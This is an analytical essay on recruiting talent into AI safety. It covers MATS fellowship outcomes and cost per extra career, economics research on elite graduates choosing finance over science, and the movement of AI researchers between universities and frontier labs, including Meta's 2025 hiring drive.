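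When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. By November 2026 it had changed the figure to 75% of those who took part before 2026. After the 2024 survey, MATS mentioned that it was separately looking up where every alumnus worked. If these percentages come from that search, they are better evidence than either survey, but MATS published them without a method or definition.

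Publications are easier to check because they don't depend on survey responses. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses publication records for 199 fellows whose last cohort was between winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25. About 73% had at least one paper. That is close to the 68% of respondents in the 2024 survey who had published alignment research, though the survey also counted blog posts.

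Short-term results can look worse. MATS followed up with fellows from its spring 2024 extension about five months later and found that 61% were working full time on AI safety and 17% had no job. The percentages fit a group of 18, so the 17% would be three people.

### Peers, mentors and the stipend

In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. Respondents could choose both, and the gap is about seven people, so this doesn't show that peers matter more. Mentors with little time or experience were less useful than others, a difference that a single percentage doesn't capture. The value of peers is also hard to separate from that of mentors, because mentors choose the fellows and strong applicants come partly for the mentors.

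About 63% of alumni met a research collaborator through MATS. One alumnus said the greatest benefit was a better picture of the field, picked up from seminars, other fellows and conversations at parties. This resembles the exposure described in the study of American inventors, except that MATS fellows were already interested in the field.

In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The site's summary emphasises connections and CVs over skills, even though more respondents credited MATS with improving their skills. This matters for judging the programme because new skills add to the research a field can do, while a better CV may only help one good candidate get a job ahead of another. A better CV does also save the employer some time in finding that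 candidate.

About 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without any stipend, which in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month. This suggests that the fellowship's other attractions were worth more than about $14,000 to them. But they answered knowing how well it had turned out, and may have assumed that MATS would still provide housing and food. The survey also leaves out people who couldn't afford to apply.

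The answer also shows little about how much pay matters to people over a career. Somebody who expects to earn $100,000 a year gives up less than 3% of five years' income by working unpaid for a summer. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, that is a difference of about 0.03, compared with 1.20 for taking a $300,000 nonprofit job instead of a $1 million job at a frontier lab. The same person might do an unpaid fellowship to get the $1 million job.

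### Other programmes and what they cost

ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches about 30 people at a time the machine-learning engineering used in safety research, and some people take it to prepare for a fellowship like MATS. The Anthropic Fellows programme is more like MATS, but a single company runs it, so a fellow's project can also serve as a long job trial there. BlueDot's courses are less demanding and open to far more people.

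BlueDot's figures imply that about 14% of the people it has reached now work full time in AI safety. It also advertises that 25% of graduates move into "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. MATS's 75% is much higher, but MATS rejects about 94% of its applicants, and many of those it accepts could probably have found a safety job without it.

A fair comparison has to account for both the cost and the number of people who would not otherwise have entered the field. MATS's stipend and computing budget came to $27,000 per fellow in summer 2026, before housing, staff and the extension. Suppose 75% of fellows end up in safety work and 60% would have done so anyway. MATS then adds 0.15 safety careers per fellow, or one for every $180,000 spent. That figure would be $54,000 if only 25% would have entered anyway, and $2.7 million if 74% would have.

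BlueDot has raised about $35 million. If it had spent all of that, its courses would have cost at most $5,000 per participant, or $385,000 for each of the 91 extra careers estimated earlier. The limit would be $70,000 per career if the courses led to 500 extra careers, and $3.5 million if they led to ten. The cost per extra career depends far more on the assumed number of extra careers than on the price of a place, so a cheap course is not necessarily a better use of money than an expensive fellowship.

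### Would the fellows have entered anyway?

There is good reason to suspect that many fellows would have entered AI safety without MATS. MATS has aimed its advertising at AI safety student groups, whose members already know about the field. The 30% who would have come unpaid were presumably keen enough to look for another way in. None of the four programmes has published data comparing its participants with the people it rejected.

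MATS aims to speed people up as well as recruit them, and someone who enters the field a year earlier does an extra year of work. If MATS brought each of 120 fellows forward by six months, a single cohort would add 60 person-years of research. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That last figure is hard to interpret because it combines both answers, and "possibly" commits a respondent to very little.

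The organisations its alumni have founded may be a stronger argument for MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit founded to test models for deception, thinks Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus, another research group, think something like their agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. MATS estimates that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. A few successful ones could justify the programme, especially if they employ people who would otherwise not have found work in AI safety. But founders can only guess what they would have done without MATS, and they are likely to be generous to a programme that helped them.

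MATS could test much of this with data it already has, using the same method as the study of medal cutoffs. It could compare what the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list were doing two years later. With one cohort, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more in the share working in safety, and with four cohorts, about ten or more. It would also have to account for people who got a place from the waiting list or reapplied successfully.

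Such a study would measure the effect on borderline applicants, who may not be the ones who matter most. If output is heavy-tailed, much of the programme's value depends on a few outstanding fellows. They are the most likely to have succeeded anyway, but an extra year in the field is also worth most for them. A lottery among all strong applicants would include them, but mentors want to choose their own fellows and might be hard to persuade.

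### Alumni who train more capable models

The skills that MATS teaches are also useful for capabilities work, and many of its mentors work at frontier labs. Three alumni reported doing capabilities work in 2024. One was on Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Another worked on both pretraining and alignment at Anthropic. The third was helping start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which hardly counts as capabilities work if judged by its aim.

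Among respondents, people working on alignment outnumbered those working on capabilities by at least 19 to one. Alumni on safety teams at the labs generally chose the alignment category, so a job at a frontier lab does not necessarily mean the programme has failed. But the surveys cover only one point in time, and someone who joins a lab to work on safety can later change teams.

The harm also depends on what these alumni would have done without MATS. An engineer who would have joined a pretraining team anyway may bring some useful caution to it. A philosopher who learned to train models at MATS and then joined such a team would add to capabilities work. One alumnus who would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better.

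MATS could select more strictly for commitment to safety, as Chris Ackerman, one of its research managers, has argued in an internal memo. But commitment is hard to measure. The question about the order of AI risks is easy to ask, but it would also be easy to game if applicants knew it counted heavily in selection. Evidence of past work on safety would be harder to fake, but relying on it would exclude talented people who have only just become interested, the group a programme could influence most.

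### Researchers and everyone else

Some people in the field complain that its programmes produce too many researchers and too few managers, policy specialists and founders. Research fellows are projected to far outnumber all other fellows in 2026, which supports this complaint. At MATS, 107 of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026 had applied to the empirical track and 17 to the policy and strategy track (people could apply to more than one). Someone who would be an ordinary researcher but an excellent manager may be rejected, or may spend a year on research just to show employers that they are serious.

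MATS accepts part of this criticism. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in field-building would come from finding more "amplifiers", people who increase what others can do, for instance by managing research. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building, and began running three cohorts a year.

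Defenders of the research route also argue that a researcher can learn to manage people on the job, while a manager without a technical background will struggle to judge which projects are worth doing. That seems right for someone who leads a research team, but less convincing for a job in government or communications. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that many technically strong candidates for governance roles did not understand how government institutions work or how policy gets made, which a research fellowship does little to teach.

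### Too few people to supervise newcomers

The same interviewees described a lack of senior researchers as a major obstacle to growth. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so an organisation with money to spare may still be unable to take on beginners. It looks instead for people who can already set their own direction. Many promising juniors therefore can't get the jobs that would give them the experience employers want.

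MATS solves part of this problem. Employers said in interviews that they trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than credentials or even publications. A fellow leaves with both a project and a mentor who can vouch for them. But some employers found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

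MATS has no similar shortage of people willing to mentor. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to accept 80 fellows. MATS may have thought some of the applicants were not good enough. Mentoring is a small commitment compared with employing someone. At one hour a week for twelve weeks, 120 fellows need 1,440 hours of meetings, less than one person's working year. A new employee needs supervision for much longer, along with a salary and a place in the organisation's plans.

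Training more fellows therefore won't by itself give the field more working researchers, and for a few years it may just leave more people competing for jobs. Eventually some fellows will become supervisors, as Hobbhahn has. If MATS trained 300 people a year and a tenth of them could lead a team four years later, it would supply about 30 new supervisors a year from 2030.

That may be too slow. The people MATS interviewed expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, and to make the ability to choose good problems and check an AI's work more valuable. Experienced engineers already get more out of AI tools than beginners, who tend to accept bad code. A field-builder with a fixed budget might therefore do better to fund longer extensions for the strongest fellows, or to recruit senior researchers from universities and companies, than to add another hundred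 places for beginners.

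## Wall Street and elite science graduates: what higher pay does

Economists have studied the competition for scientific talent between finance and research more closely than any other. Before the 2008 financial crisis, between 20% and 30% of MIT, Harvard, Yale and Princeton graduates who went straight into work took jobs in finance. According to *Dartmouth's Wall Street Plague* (2025), a student column in The Dartmouth, 33% of Dartmouth College's 2023 graduates were working in finance that autumn. Critics worry that high pay draws people into finance who would otherwise have made discoveries. This assumes that these graduates would have been good researchers and that pay attracted them to finance.

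### Which MIT graduates chose finance

*Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street* (Shu, 2016) matched MIT graduates with US patent records and, for the classes of 2006 to 2008, with a survey of what they did after college. Of the science and engineering majors whose first step after college is known, 46% went to graduate school in those fields, 19% took jobs in them and about 9% went into finance. Almost a quarter of mathematics majors went into finance.

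A one-standard-deviation rise in a student's grade average was associated with 40% more patents and a 3.9-percentage-point lower chance of entering finance, from a base of 8.8%. So on average, finance hired people who were less likely to invent things than their classmates.

Students with high grades avoided jobs in science and engineering companies about as much as they avoided finance. They mostly went to graduate school, and could still have gone to Wall Street later. For example, only 1.4% of physics majors took a first job in finance, but 9.5% worked in finance some years later. Fewer than 5% of those who began in science or engineering had moved to finance by August 2014, but some of them would only just have finished a doctorate by then.

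Grades also reflect effort, and a student who plans to work at a bank has less reason to aim for top marks in thermodynamics. Among mathematics and engineering majors, students who went into finance had started college with nearly the same academic record as those who went into science or engineering. The gap in grades opened in the first year and was widest in the last.

| When measured | Lead of the science and engineering group over the finance group, in standard deviations |
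|---|---|
| Admission to MIT | 0.17 |
| First-year grades | 0.45 |
| Second-year grades | 0.45 |
| Third-year grades | 0.42 |
| Final-year grades | 0.63 |

The finance group was also about 50% more likely to play varsity sports or belong to a fraternity or sorority. They may have been more sociable people who would never have enjoyed laboratory work, or the prospect of a finance job may already have changed how they spent their time at college.

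An earlier draft, *Are the “Best and Brightest” Going into Finance* (Shu, 2014), gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. It separated quantitative jobs, such as trading and hedge fund work, from the rest of finance. Graduates who took quantitative jobs had the highest average admission scores of any group, higher even than those who went to graduate school. Their starting salaries averaged about $90,000 before bonuses, compared with roughly $68,000 for all MIT graduates who took jobs, a gap of 0.28 on the logarithmic scale used earlier.

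The strongest MIT students might care more about research than equally able students elsewhere, so Shu checked whether the pattern held at other universities by tracing 462 of the roughly 860 students who placed in the top 100 of the Putnam competition between 1994 and 2014. The five highest scorers each year were significantly less likely than the others to have worked or interned in finance, and more likely to be in research. About 10% of the top 100 who graduated between 2006 and 2008 took a first job in finance, less than half the rate for MIT's mathematics majors. The true share may be a little higher, because people in finance are harder to find online than academics. Still, this is the best evidence here on exceptional talent, and it suggests that finance at its peak attracted a minority of the strongest young mathematicians.

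### What happened when the jobs disappeared

The 2008 financial crisis created a natural experiment by removing many finance jobs for reasons unrelated to MIT students. Of the science and engineering majors who graduated in 2009, 5.3% went into finance. These students had nearly finished their degrees when the crisis came, so what they did instead suggests what earlier graduates would have done if they hadn't gone into finance.

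In Shu's 2014 draft, where students went instead of finance during the recession depended on what they had studied. Among students who had concentrated on engineering, entry into finance fell by almost half, and entry into graduate school rose by about ten percentage points. That rise was larger than the drop in finance, so the recession must also have sent other engineers to graduate school. Students of management or economics with no science major mostly ended up travelling, volunteering or still looking for work. Students with majors in both science and engineering hardly left finance, but fewer of them became investment banking analysts and more became traders or joined hedge funds.

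The people who lost out also had weaker records, with admission scores about two thirds of a standard deviation below those of the average finance recruit. A smaller finance industry therefore kept most of its ablest recruits, so few of them went into research.

Younger students had more time to change their plans after the crisis. The 2014 draft grouped the classes of 2010 to 2012 together and found no change in their choice of major. In the 2016 version, Shu looked at each class separately and found that the class of 2012, who were in their first year when the crisis hit, had moved about three percentage points towards science and engineering. The students who switched had below-average admission scores. This suggests that the prospect of a finance job changed the plans of a few first-year students and affected the strongest students least. The evidence is weak because it comes from one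 class during a general recession, but it fits the rest of the study.

The crisis reduced the number of jobs, while average starting salaries in quantitative finance rose by almost 10% for the people who still got in. In the chain of shares set out earlier, it lowered the share of people who got an offer and left the comparison between offers much the same. It therefore wasn't a test of what higher pay does, though people sometimes treat it as one.

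### Does finance pay more because its staff are more able?

Two large studies of pay reach conflicting conclusions. In *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, Célérier and Vallée (2015) studied French engineering schools, which admit most students by their rank in a national exam. Candidates prepare for two years and sit more than 80 hours of tests. The economists sorted the schools into ten tiers by selectivity, with the École Polytechnique alone at the top, and matched the tiers with almost 200,000 survey responses on pay from 1983 to 2011.

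Engineers in finance earned 25% more on average than similar engineers in other sectors. Graduating from a school one tier higher was associated with 6.3% more pay in finance but only 1.9% more in the rest of the economy. Once Célérier and Vallée accounted for this difference, the remaining finance premium was 2.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that talent explains nearly all of the premium.

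That conclusion is easy to misread. Their scale starts at the lowest tier, so 2.4% is the premium for graduates of the least selective schools. At the top, nine tiers up, the same figures imply a premium of about 50%:

0.024 + 9 × (0.063 − 0.019) = 0.42, and e^0.42 ≈ 1.52.

Able people are the ones who gain by going into finance, and their gain had grown by the 2000s. Each higher tier of ability came with 2.8% more pay in finance in the 1980s and 7.5% more in the 2000s, while the increase stayed near 2% outside finance.

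Graduates of selective schools do not seem to earn more only because they know the right people. Célérier and Vallée found the same pattern among engineers whose parents had no degree, and an even steeper one among those working abroad, where French school networks should matter less. Within a single school, people who had graduated young also gained more from working in finance. A likely reason is scale, because a good trading decision takes no more work with €100 million than with €1 million. In the published version (Célérier and Vallée 2019), more talented people ran larger projects, and pay rose with project size. Both relationships were stronger in finance than in other industries.

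Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2022), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, asked whether finance hired abler people as its pay rose. They had earnings records for the whole Swedish workforce from 1990 to 2017, and results from the military service tests that nearly all men took at about 18. These included a cognitive score and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and independence, both on a scale of 1 to 9. Finance paid about 20% more than the rest of the private sector in 1990 and about 70% more in 2014, while its share of jobs stayed roughly constant. If finance had come to need more talent, it should have replaced some of its staff with abler people.

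Finance workers scored higher than other workers throughout the period, but their lead stayed flat or shrank. Men with the top cognitive score, about 4% of those tested, were around 1.2 times as common in finance as elsewhere at both the start and end of the period. Men with the top psychological rating went from 2.5 times as common to just over twice as common.

Pay also rose for staff whose jobs need no special ability. In 1990 a doorkeeper at a Swedish finance firm earned 7% more than a doorkeeper elsewhere, and by 2010 the difference was 43%. Böhm and colleagues attribute up to half of the rise in finance's relative pay to rent sharing, and less than a fifth to talent and education together. Rent sharing means that firms with profits above the competitive level pass some of them on to employees.

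The findings conflict partly because the economists studied different people. The French data contain only graduate engineers, so they can't show what happened to doorkeepers, and finance could easily share its profits with all its workers while paying its best traders far more. But Böhm and colleagues also compared men with different test scores and found no lasting increase in what finance paid for ability. The advantage of the top scorers grew in the booms around 2000 and 2007 and then shrank. The French comparison ends with the 2000s, so part of the rise it found may also have come from a boom.

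The Swedish data are better for studying finance as a whole because they cover everyone, while fewer than one in five French engineers answered the survey. The French data are more useful for studying exceptional talent because the Swedish test score groups the top 4% together, so it can't separate olympiad medalists from conscripts who were merely very bright.

Neither study shows how many of the ablest people changed their plans. The closest figures are for Swedish engineering graduates with the top cognitive score. The share going into finance rose from about 1% in 1990 to 3% in 2014. Over much the same period, the share going into information technology rose from under 10% to about 20%, even though pay in finance was rising strongly relative to pay in technology. Because technology firms were creating a great many jobs while finance was not, the number of openings, and perhaps the interest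 of the work, seems to have mattered more to these engineers than faster pay growth.

### What scientists give up to do research

Some people will also take less money for work they want to do. Shu cites a study of postdoctoral biologists by the economist Scott Stern, who compared several job offers made to each biologist and found that they were willing to accept lower pay for the chance to do independent research.

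The best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide the pay they give up for that freedom. Suppose a strong biologist can earn $120,000 in a job that forbids publishing or $90,000 in one that allows it, and takes the second. A weaker biologist is offered only a job without publishing, at $80,000. Comparing the jobs they accepted makes it look as if freedom comes with an extra $10,000, when the strong biologist gave up $30,000 to get it. Stern's data had this problem, and he found the negative relationship between pay and research freedom only by comparing offers made to the same person.

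Jobs that let scientists publish paid an estimated 25% or so less. On the logarithmic scale, that discount is 0.29, about a quarter of the 1.20 gap between the $1 million and $300,000 jobs in the earlier example. The freedom to publish would help a nonprofit recruit, but would not by itself make up for such a large difference in pay.

The discount is an average market price, and individual scientists may value freedom at much more or much less. Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann surveyed doctoral students and found that those who wanted to work in industry cared more about salary, and less about publishing and freedom, than those who wanted academic jobs. They later asked young scientists how much extra pay they would need to accept a job where they could not publish. Some wanted a lot and others wanted nothing, which counts against a general discount. The choices were hypothetical, and a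 hypothetical salary is easier to turn down than a real one. Still, the variation helps explain the MIT results. If tastes differ this much, a high salary will mainly attract people who already cared least about research, and some of them may be extremely able.

### What comes with the pay

Finance offers more than money, and some of its appeal reaches students before they have thought about pay. The sociologist Amy Binder and two graduate students interviewed 60 students and recent alumni of Harvard and Stanford. Binder's brief for the Scholars Strategy Network reports that students' ambitions to work in finance and consulting were shaped by recruiting systems that firms and universities had built together since the 1980s. In Goldhill's *The prestige of a career in finance is a marketing tool*, Binder describes the jobs as both prestigious and a reasonable next step. A student with no firm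 plans can take one without deciding what to do in life.

Early banking recruits did not always know what they were joining. Gottlieb's history of Wall Street recruiting in the 1980s describes a graduate, Calian, who applied to Merrill Lynch on a whim and had to look up "capital market" before the interview. He was soon working 90-hour weeks, and said the job took stamina rather than "any great brainpower". He also found it more fun than reporting on deals, a reason that would not show up in a comparison of salaries.

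A first job can have lasting effects. Oyer (2006), in *The Making of an Investment Banker*, found that more new graduates of elite business schools start on Wall Street when the stock market is strong than when it is weak. Those who started there because they graduated in a good year were also much more likely to work there later. They can't have differed much in talent or taste from people who graduated two years earlier, so the timing of the first offer must itself have mattered. Business students are older and less scientific than MIT undergraduates, but 61% of the MIT science and engineering majors who started in finance were still in it at least six years later.

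Early entry may also explain why rising pay did not draw more talent into Swedish finance. Most people in the industry there join by age 30, and Böhm and colleagues found suggestive evidence that family and local connections help them get in. A physicist who notices the pay gap at 35 may be too late to enter. Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio (2021), who used résumés to follow 11,255 finance professionals, similarly argue that people choose between whole careers, so the pay gap at one date is a poor predictor of where talent will go.

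Quick feedback is harder to separate from pay, because both depend on how soon a trader's profits become visible. This takes only days or months, so the firm can reward good decisions and the trader can see which decisions were good. Former olympiad contestants who had left research often said they wanted quick, visible results, and trading offers these even to someone who doesn't care about the bonus. Able colleagues also attract recruits. Quantitative finance employs about 12% of the medalists whose jobs Das could trace, so a new recruit may find friends from the olympiad team there. High pay helped to gather those people, but a newcomer might join to work with them.

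None of these studies varied pay while holding the rest constant, so they don't show how many graduates finance would attract at a researcher's salary, but they do put some limits on the effect of pay. If a doctoral student lives on $30,000 a year, a $90,000 trading job pays three times as much, a difference of 1.10 on the logarithmic scale, yet far more MIT science graduates chose graduate school than finance. A doctorate often leads to better pay later, so they give up less than that gap implies. But the students with the best grades and the highest Putnam scores were also the most likely to choose research, which would be surprising if they mainly wanted money. Pay probably has its largest effect on very able people who like solving problems but have no strong attachment to research, and the admission scores of MIT's quantitative finance recruits suggest there are many such people.

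A research employer could offer these people several of finance's other attractions without matching its salaries. It could make offers in the autumn of the final year, when banks do, rather than the following spring. It could also hire several friends at once and give them short projects with clear results before asking them to spend three years on an open problem. If an employer tried this at a random half of its campuses and kept pay the same at all of them, it would learn more about the effect of recruiting than the finance studies can show.

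## The competition for AI researchers: pay, computing power and employer reputation

Scientists who join trading firms mostly leave research, but those who join a frontier AI lab can keep doing it, with a trader's pay and more computing power than a university could afford. Because the lab offers all three, it is hard to tell which one persuaded them. For most of the past 25 years the main alternative to a company was a university job, so the best data are about moves from universities to companies.

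### From universities to companies

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and pay. The share working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The study calls this whole group "industry", which is a little misleading because it includes hospitals and nonprofits, so a professor who left for a safety nonprofit would be counted as moving to industry.

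Younger researchers were the most likely to move. About 4.4% of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry in 2010, and 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, the growth came from moves to companies that were over 20 years old and had more than 1,000 employees. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers work best with a lot of data and computing power. But Google was founded in 1998 and turned 20 in about 2018, so part of the change may just be Google moving into the older group.

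The Census data end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* have later figures for new doctorates.

| Share of new doctorates taking jobs in industry | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, United States and Canada | 77% | 72% | 65% | not yet published |
| All computing, United States | 63% | 60% | 55% | 61% |

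Stanford HAI thinks the fall in the first row challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. But companies hired slightly more new AI PhD graduates in 2024 (288) than in 2022 (280), while university hires rose from 79 to 145. The second row suggests that the shift may have been temporary. Some of the 145 will probably join companies later, because a new graduate's first university job is often a postdoctoral post lasting two or three years.

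The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that only 7.5% of the professors and other staff whom computing departments lost in 2025 went to industry, while 39% retired and 38% moved to another university. Recruitment may be a bigger problem than losing staff to companies. The most common reason departments failed to fill a post was that candidates turned it down (46%), compared with 21% for not finding anyone suitable. The survey doesn't show how many of the candidates who declined chose a company over another university.

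These figures probably also miss professors on leave. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) describes four professors who agreed to join Google, Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026, all on leave from their universities. Three were economists, but computer scientists can make the same arrangement. Some will return, and their departments can't easily replace them in the meantime.

### What happens to their students and their research

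Even a few departures could matter if the professors were training many students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied what happened to students after AI professors left North American universities for companies. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, summarises an early version of their results, based on about 3,000 alumni in science and engineering, 363 AI entrepreneurs and 177 AI start-ups. After a departure, students from the affected university founded fewer AI start-ups, and those start-ups were less successful and raised less early funding. Rise Networks cites a University of Rochester count, apparently from the same research, of 153 professors who left over 15 years, or about ten a year.

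The result fits the evidence from Germany in the 1930s that students suffer when a department loses good researchers. But start-ups are an odd measure of what students learned. When Geoffrey Hinton sold a start-up to Google in 2013 and moved there, two of his graduate students went with him. Students who follow their professor into a company don't immediately found their own, so fewer start-ups could partly mean that a professor's move gave students good jobs.

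Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave universities for industry. The papers these scholars wrote after moving tended to be less novel and to have less impact.

That doesn't necessarily mean they did worse research. Three years after moving to industry, the researchers in the Census data were publishing 65% fewer papers a year, relative to similar people who had moved between universities, and were getting about six times as many patents. The papers a company lets its researchers publish may not be their best work. Companies also tend to recruit people soon after a great success, and most people's next few papers would be less remarkable wherever they worked.

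Publishing fewer papers does more harm to safety research than to most commercial research, because a safety method that stays inside one lab can't protect anyone from another lab's model. Tiku quotes Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, as saying that former academics have sent him policy papers their new employers would not let them publish. Carson did not name the companies, so it is hard to know how common this is.

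### Pay or computing power

Pay for the best-paid AI researchers has risen much faster in industry than in universities. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. Pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, industry's lead grew from 0.68 to 1.60, which is larger than the 1.20 gap between the lab and the nonprofit in the first example.

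The typical gap is much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, a difference of 0.53 log points. The university average includes some doctoral students, so this difference overstates the gap between people at the same career stage. Comparing people who changed jobs gives a better estimate. Those who left for industry later earned 63% more (0.49 log points) than similar researchers who moved to another university. For scientists in all fields, the premium was 23%.

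An ordinary AI researcher who moves to industry gets a raise of much less than 100%, so something else plausibly matters too, most obviously computing power. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that private firms now hold so much of the necessary data, hardware and engineering talent that universities should stop trying to compete with them at the frontier. Someone who wants to find out how the largest models learn has to work at an organization that trains them.

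Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what their employer builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. But people may prefer to give these reasons rather than say they moved for the money. Access to computing power is also partly a route to higher pay, as a 25-year-old might take a job for its hardware in order to earn more at 28. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that many of Meta's recruits had already worked at companies such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which can give people experience with some of the largest computing systems in the world.

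Joint posts might help show whether computing power is the main thing drawing professors to industry. Fortune (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep a part-time university job. Professors disagree about whether these posts have become rarer. If computing power were the main attraction, many professors should be content with a joint post, and removing that option should push some of them to leave academia altogether.

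A funder could test this more directly by using a lottery to award large computing grants to young academics. At the 2021 rate, about 18% of AI researchers under 40 would leave for industry within three years. With 200 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%. If the grants made no difference, the funder would learn that it needs to pay people more or give up competing for them. The result would matter more for experiments on large models than for theoretical safety work, which needs little hardware.

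### Meta's recruiting drive

In 2025 Meta had money and computing power but was behind its rivals. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang went on to lead a new "superintelligence" group at Meta. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reported the first group of recruits from OpenAI. A few days later, *Meta Hires Four More OpenAI Researchers* (Huang) named Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren as the next.

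There is much better evidence of who joined Meta than of what Meta offered them. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes offers of up to hundreds of millions of dollars. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites the best-known figure, a reported package of $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, for a researcher who had co-founded a start-up. Compared with a $1 million job, the lead on pay is 4.1 on the logarithmic scale, which would outweigh almost any plausible difference in prestige or fit. Such packages usually consist largely of shares that the recruit receives only by staying, so the headline figure is closer to a maximum than to a salary.

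Rival executives are a worse source on pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses and that none of his best people had accepted. Altman had an obvious interest in making those who left look greedy and those who stayed look loyal. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta that month, denied receiving such a bonus. Both statements could be true, since Meta may have offered the money to somebody else, but a competitor's passing remark shouldn't count as a documented offer.

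Some people did refuse. By August 2025, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, had reportedly turned down a package that could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. By October he had joined Meta, so his refusal is weak evidence that some people can't be hired with money. A co-founder who refuses also keeps a large stake in the start-up, so the sacrifice may be far smaller than the offer. To learn how much someone values their current job, we would need to know what it pays as well as what they turned down.

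Axios reports that several of Meta's most prized hires soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Keenable's lists of moves, compiled by machine from public reports, give some idea of the scale, but they disagree badly. Three lists covering roughly the same period, from January 2025 to late August 2026, contain 21, 41 and 68 moves between frontier labs. In the longest, Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026), 29 people joined Meta and 18 left, though some of those who left had been there before the hiring drive began. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) places most of the moves to Meta in June and July 2025 and shows OpenAI and Anthropic gaining more people in 2026.

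Very high pay therefore seems able to move a group of leading researchers within weeks, but not to keep them. Pay may still be the main influence, since anyone Meta had valued so highly could expect a good offer elsewhere. But Meta also had plenty of computing power, which suggests that pay and computing power together are not enough to keep researchers.

Meta may also have benefited from hiring researchers who did little work for it. The International Center for Law & Economics discusses a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, who argue that large companies sometimes hire top AI researchers to keep them from rivals. The centre is sceptical of the argument, and notes that economists tend to reach for monopoly explanations when they don't understand a business practice. If Wu and Qian are right, though, a safety organisation that hires such a researcher slows capabilities work less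 than one would expect from the person's salary, because they were doing little of it.

### Does a sense of mission keep people?

Anthropic is the most natural place to look for the effect of moral concern on recruiting, because its founders left OpenAI and set it up as a company focused on safety. People often attribute its success in recruiting to belief in that purpose, but it has also grown very fast, its shares have risen, and it employs many researchers whom others want to work with. Each of these would give people a reason to stay even if they cared nothing about safety.

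When a lab's share price rises, the financial incentive to stay is particularly easy to mistake for loyalty. Suppose a researcher joins a lab and receives $2 million in shares, handed over in equal parts across four years. If the price rises fivefold in the first year, each remaining year's shares are worth $2.5 million instead of $500,000. A rival that could have hired this person for $1 million a year now has to offer much more. An observer sees only that the researcher turned down a large salary to stay at a company with a mission.

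A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about new staff coming for the money rather than the mission. Some candidates want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. Some expect their skills to lose value as AI automates more of the research, which gives them a reason to care about money now that they might not have had in 2020.

Researchers' moves between AI companies in 2026 don't support any simple explanation. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize for work at Google DeepMind, went to Anthropic. In Keenable's longest list, seven researchers moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, more than from any other source. Google pays well and has enormous computing resources, so Anthropic must have offered them something more. That could be its mission or faster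 growth in the value of its shares.

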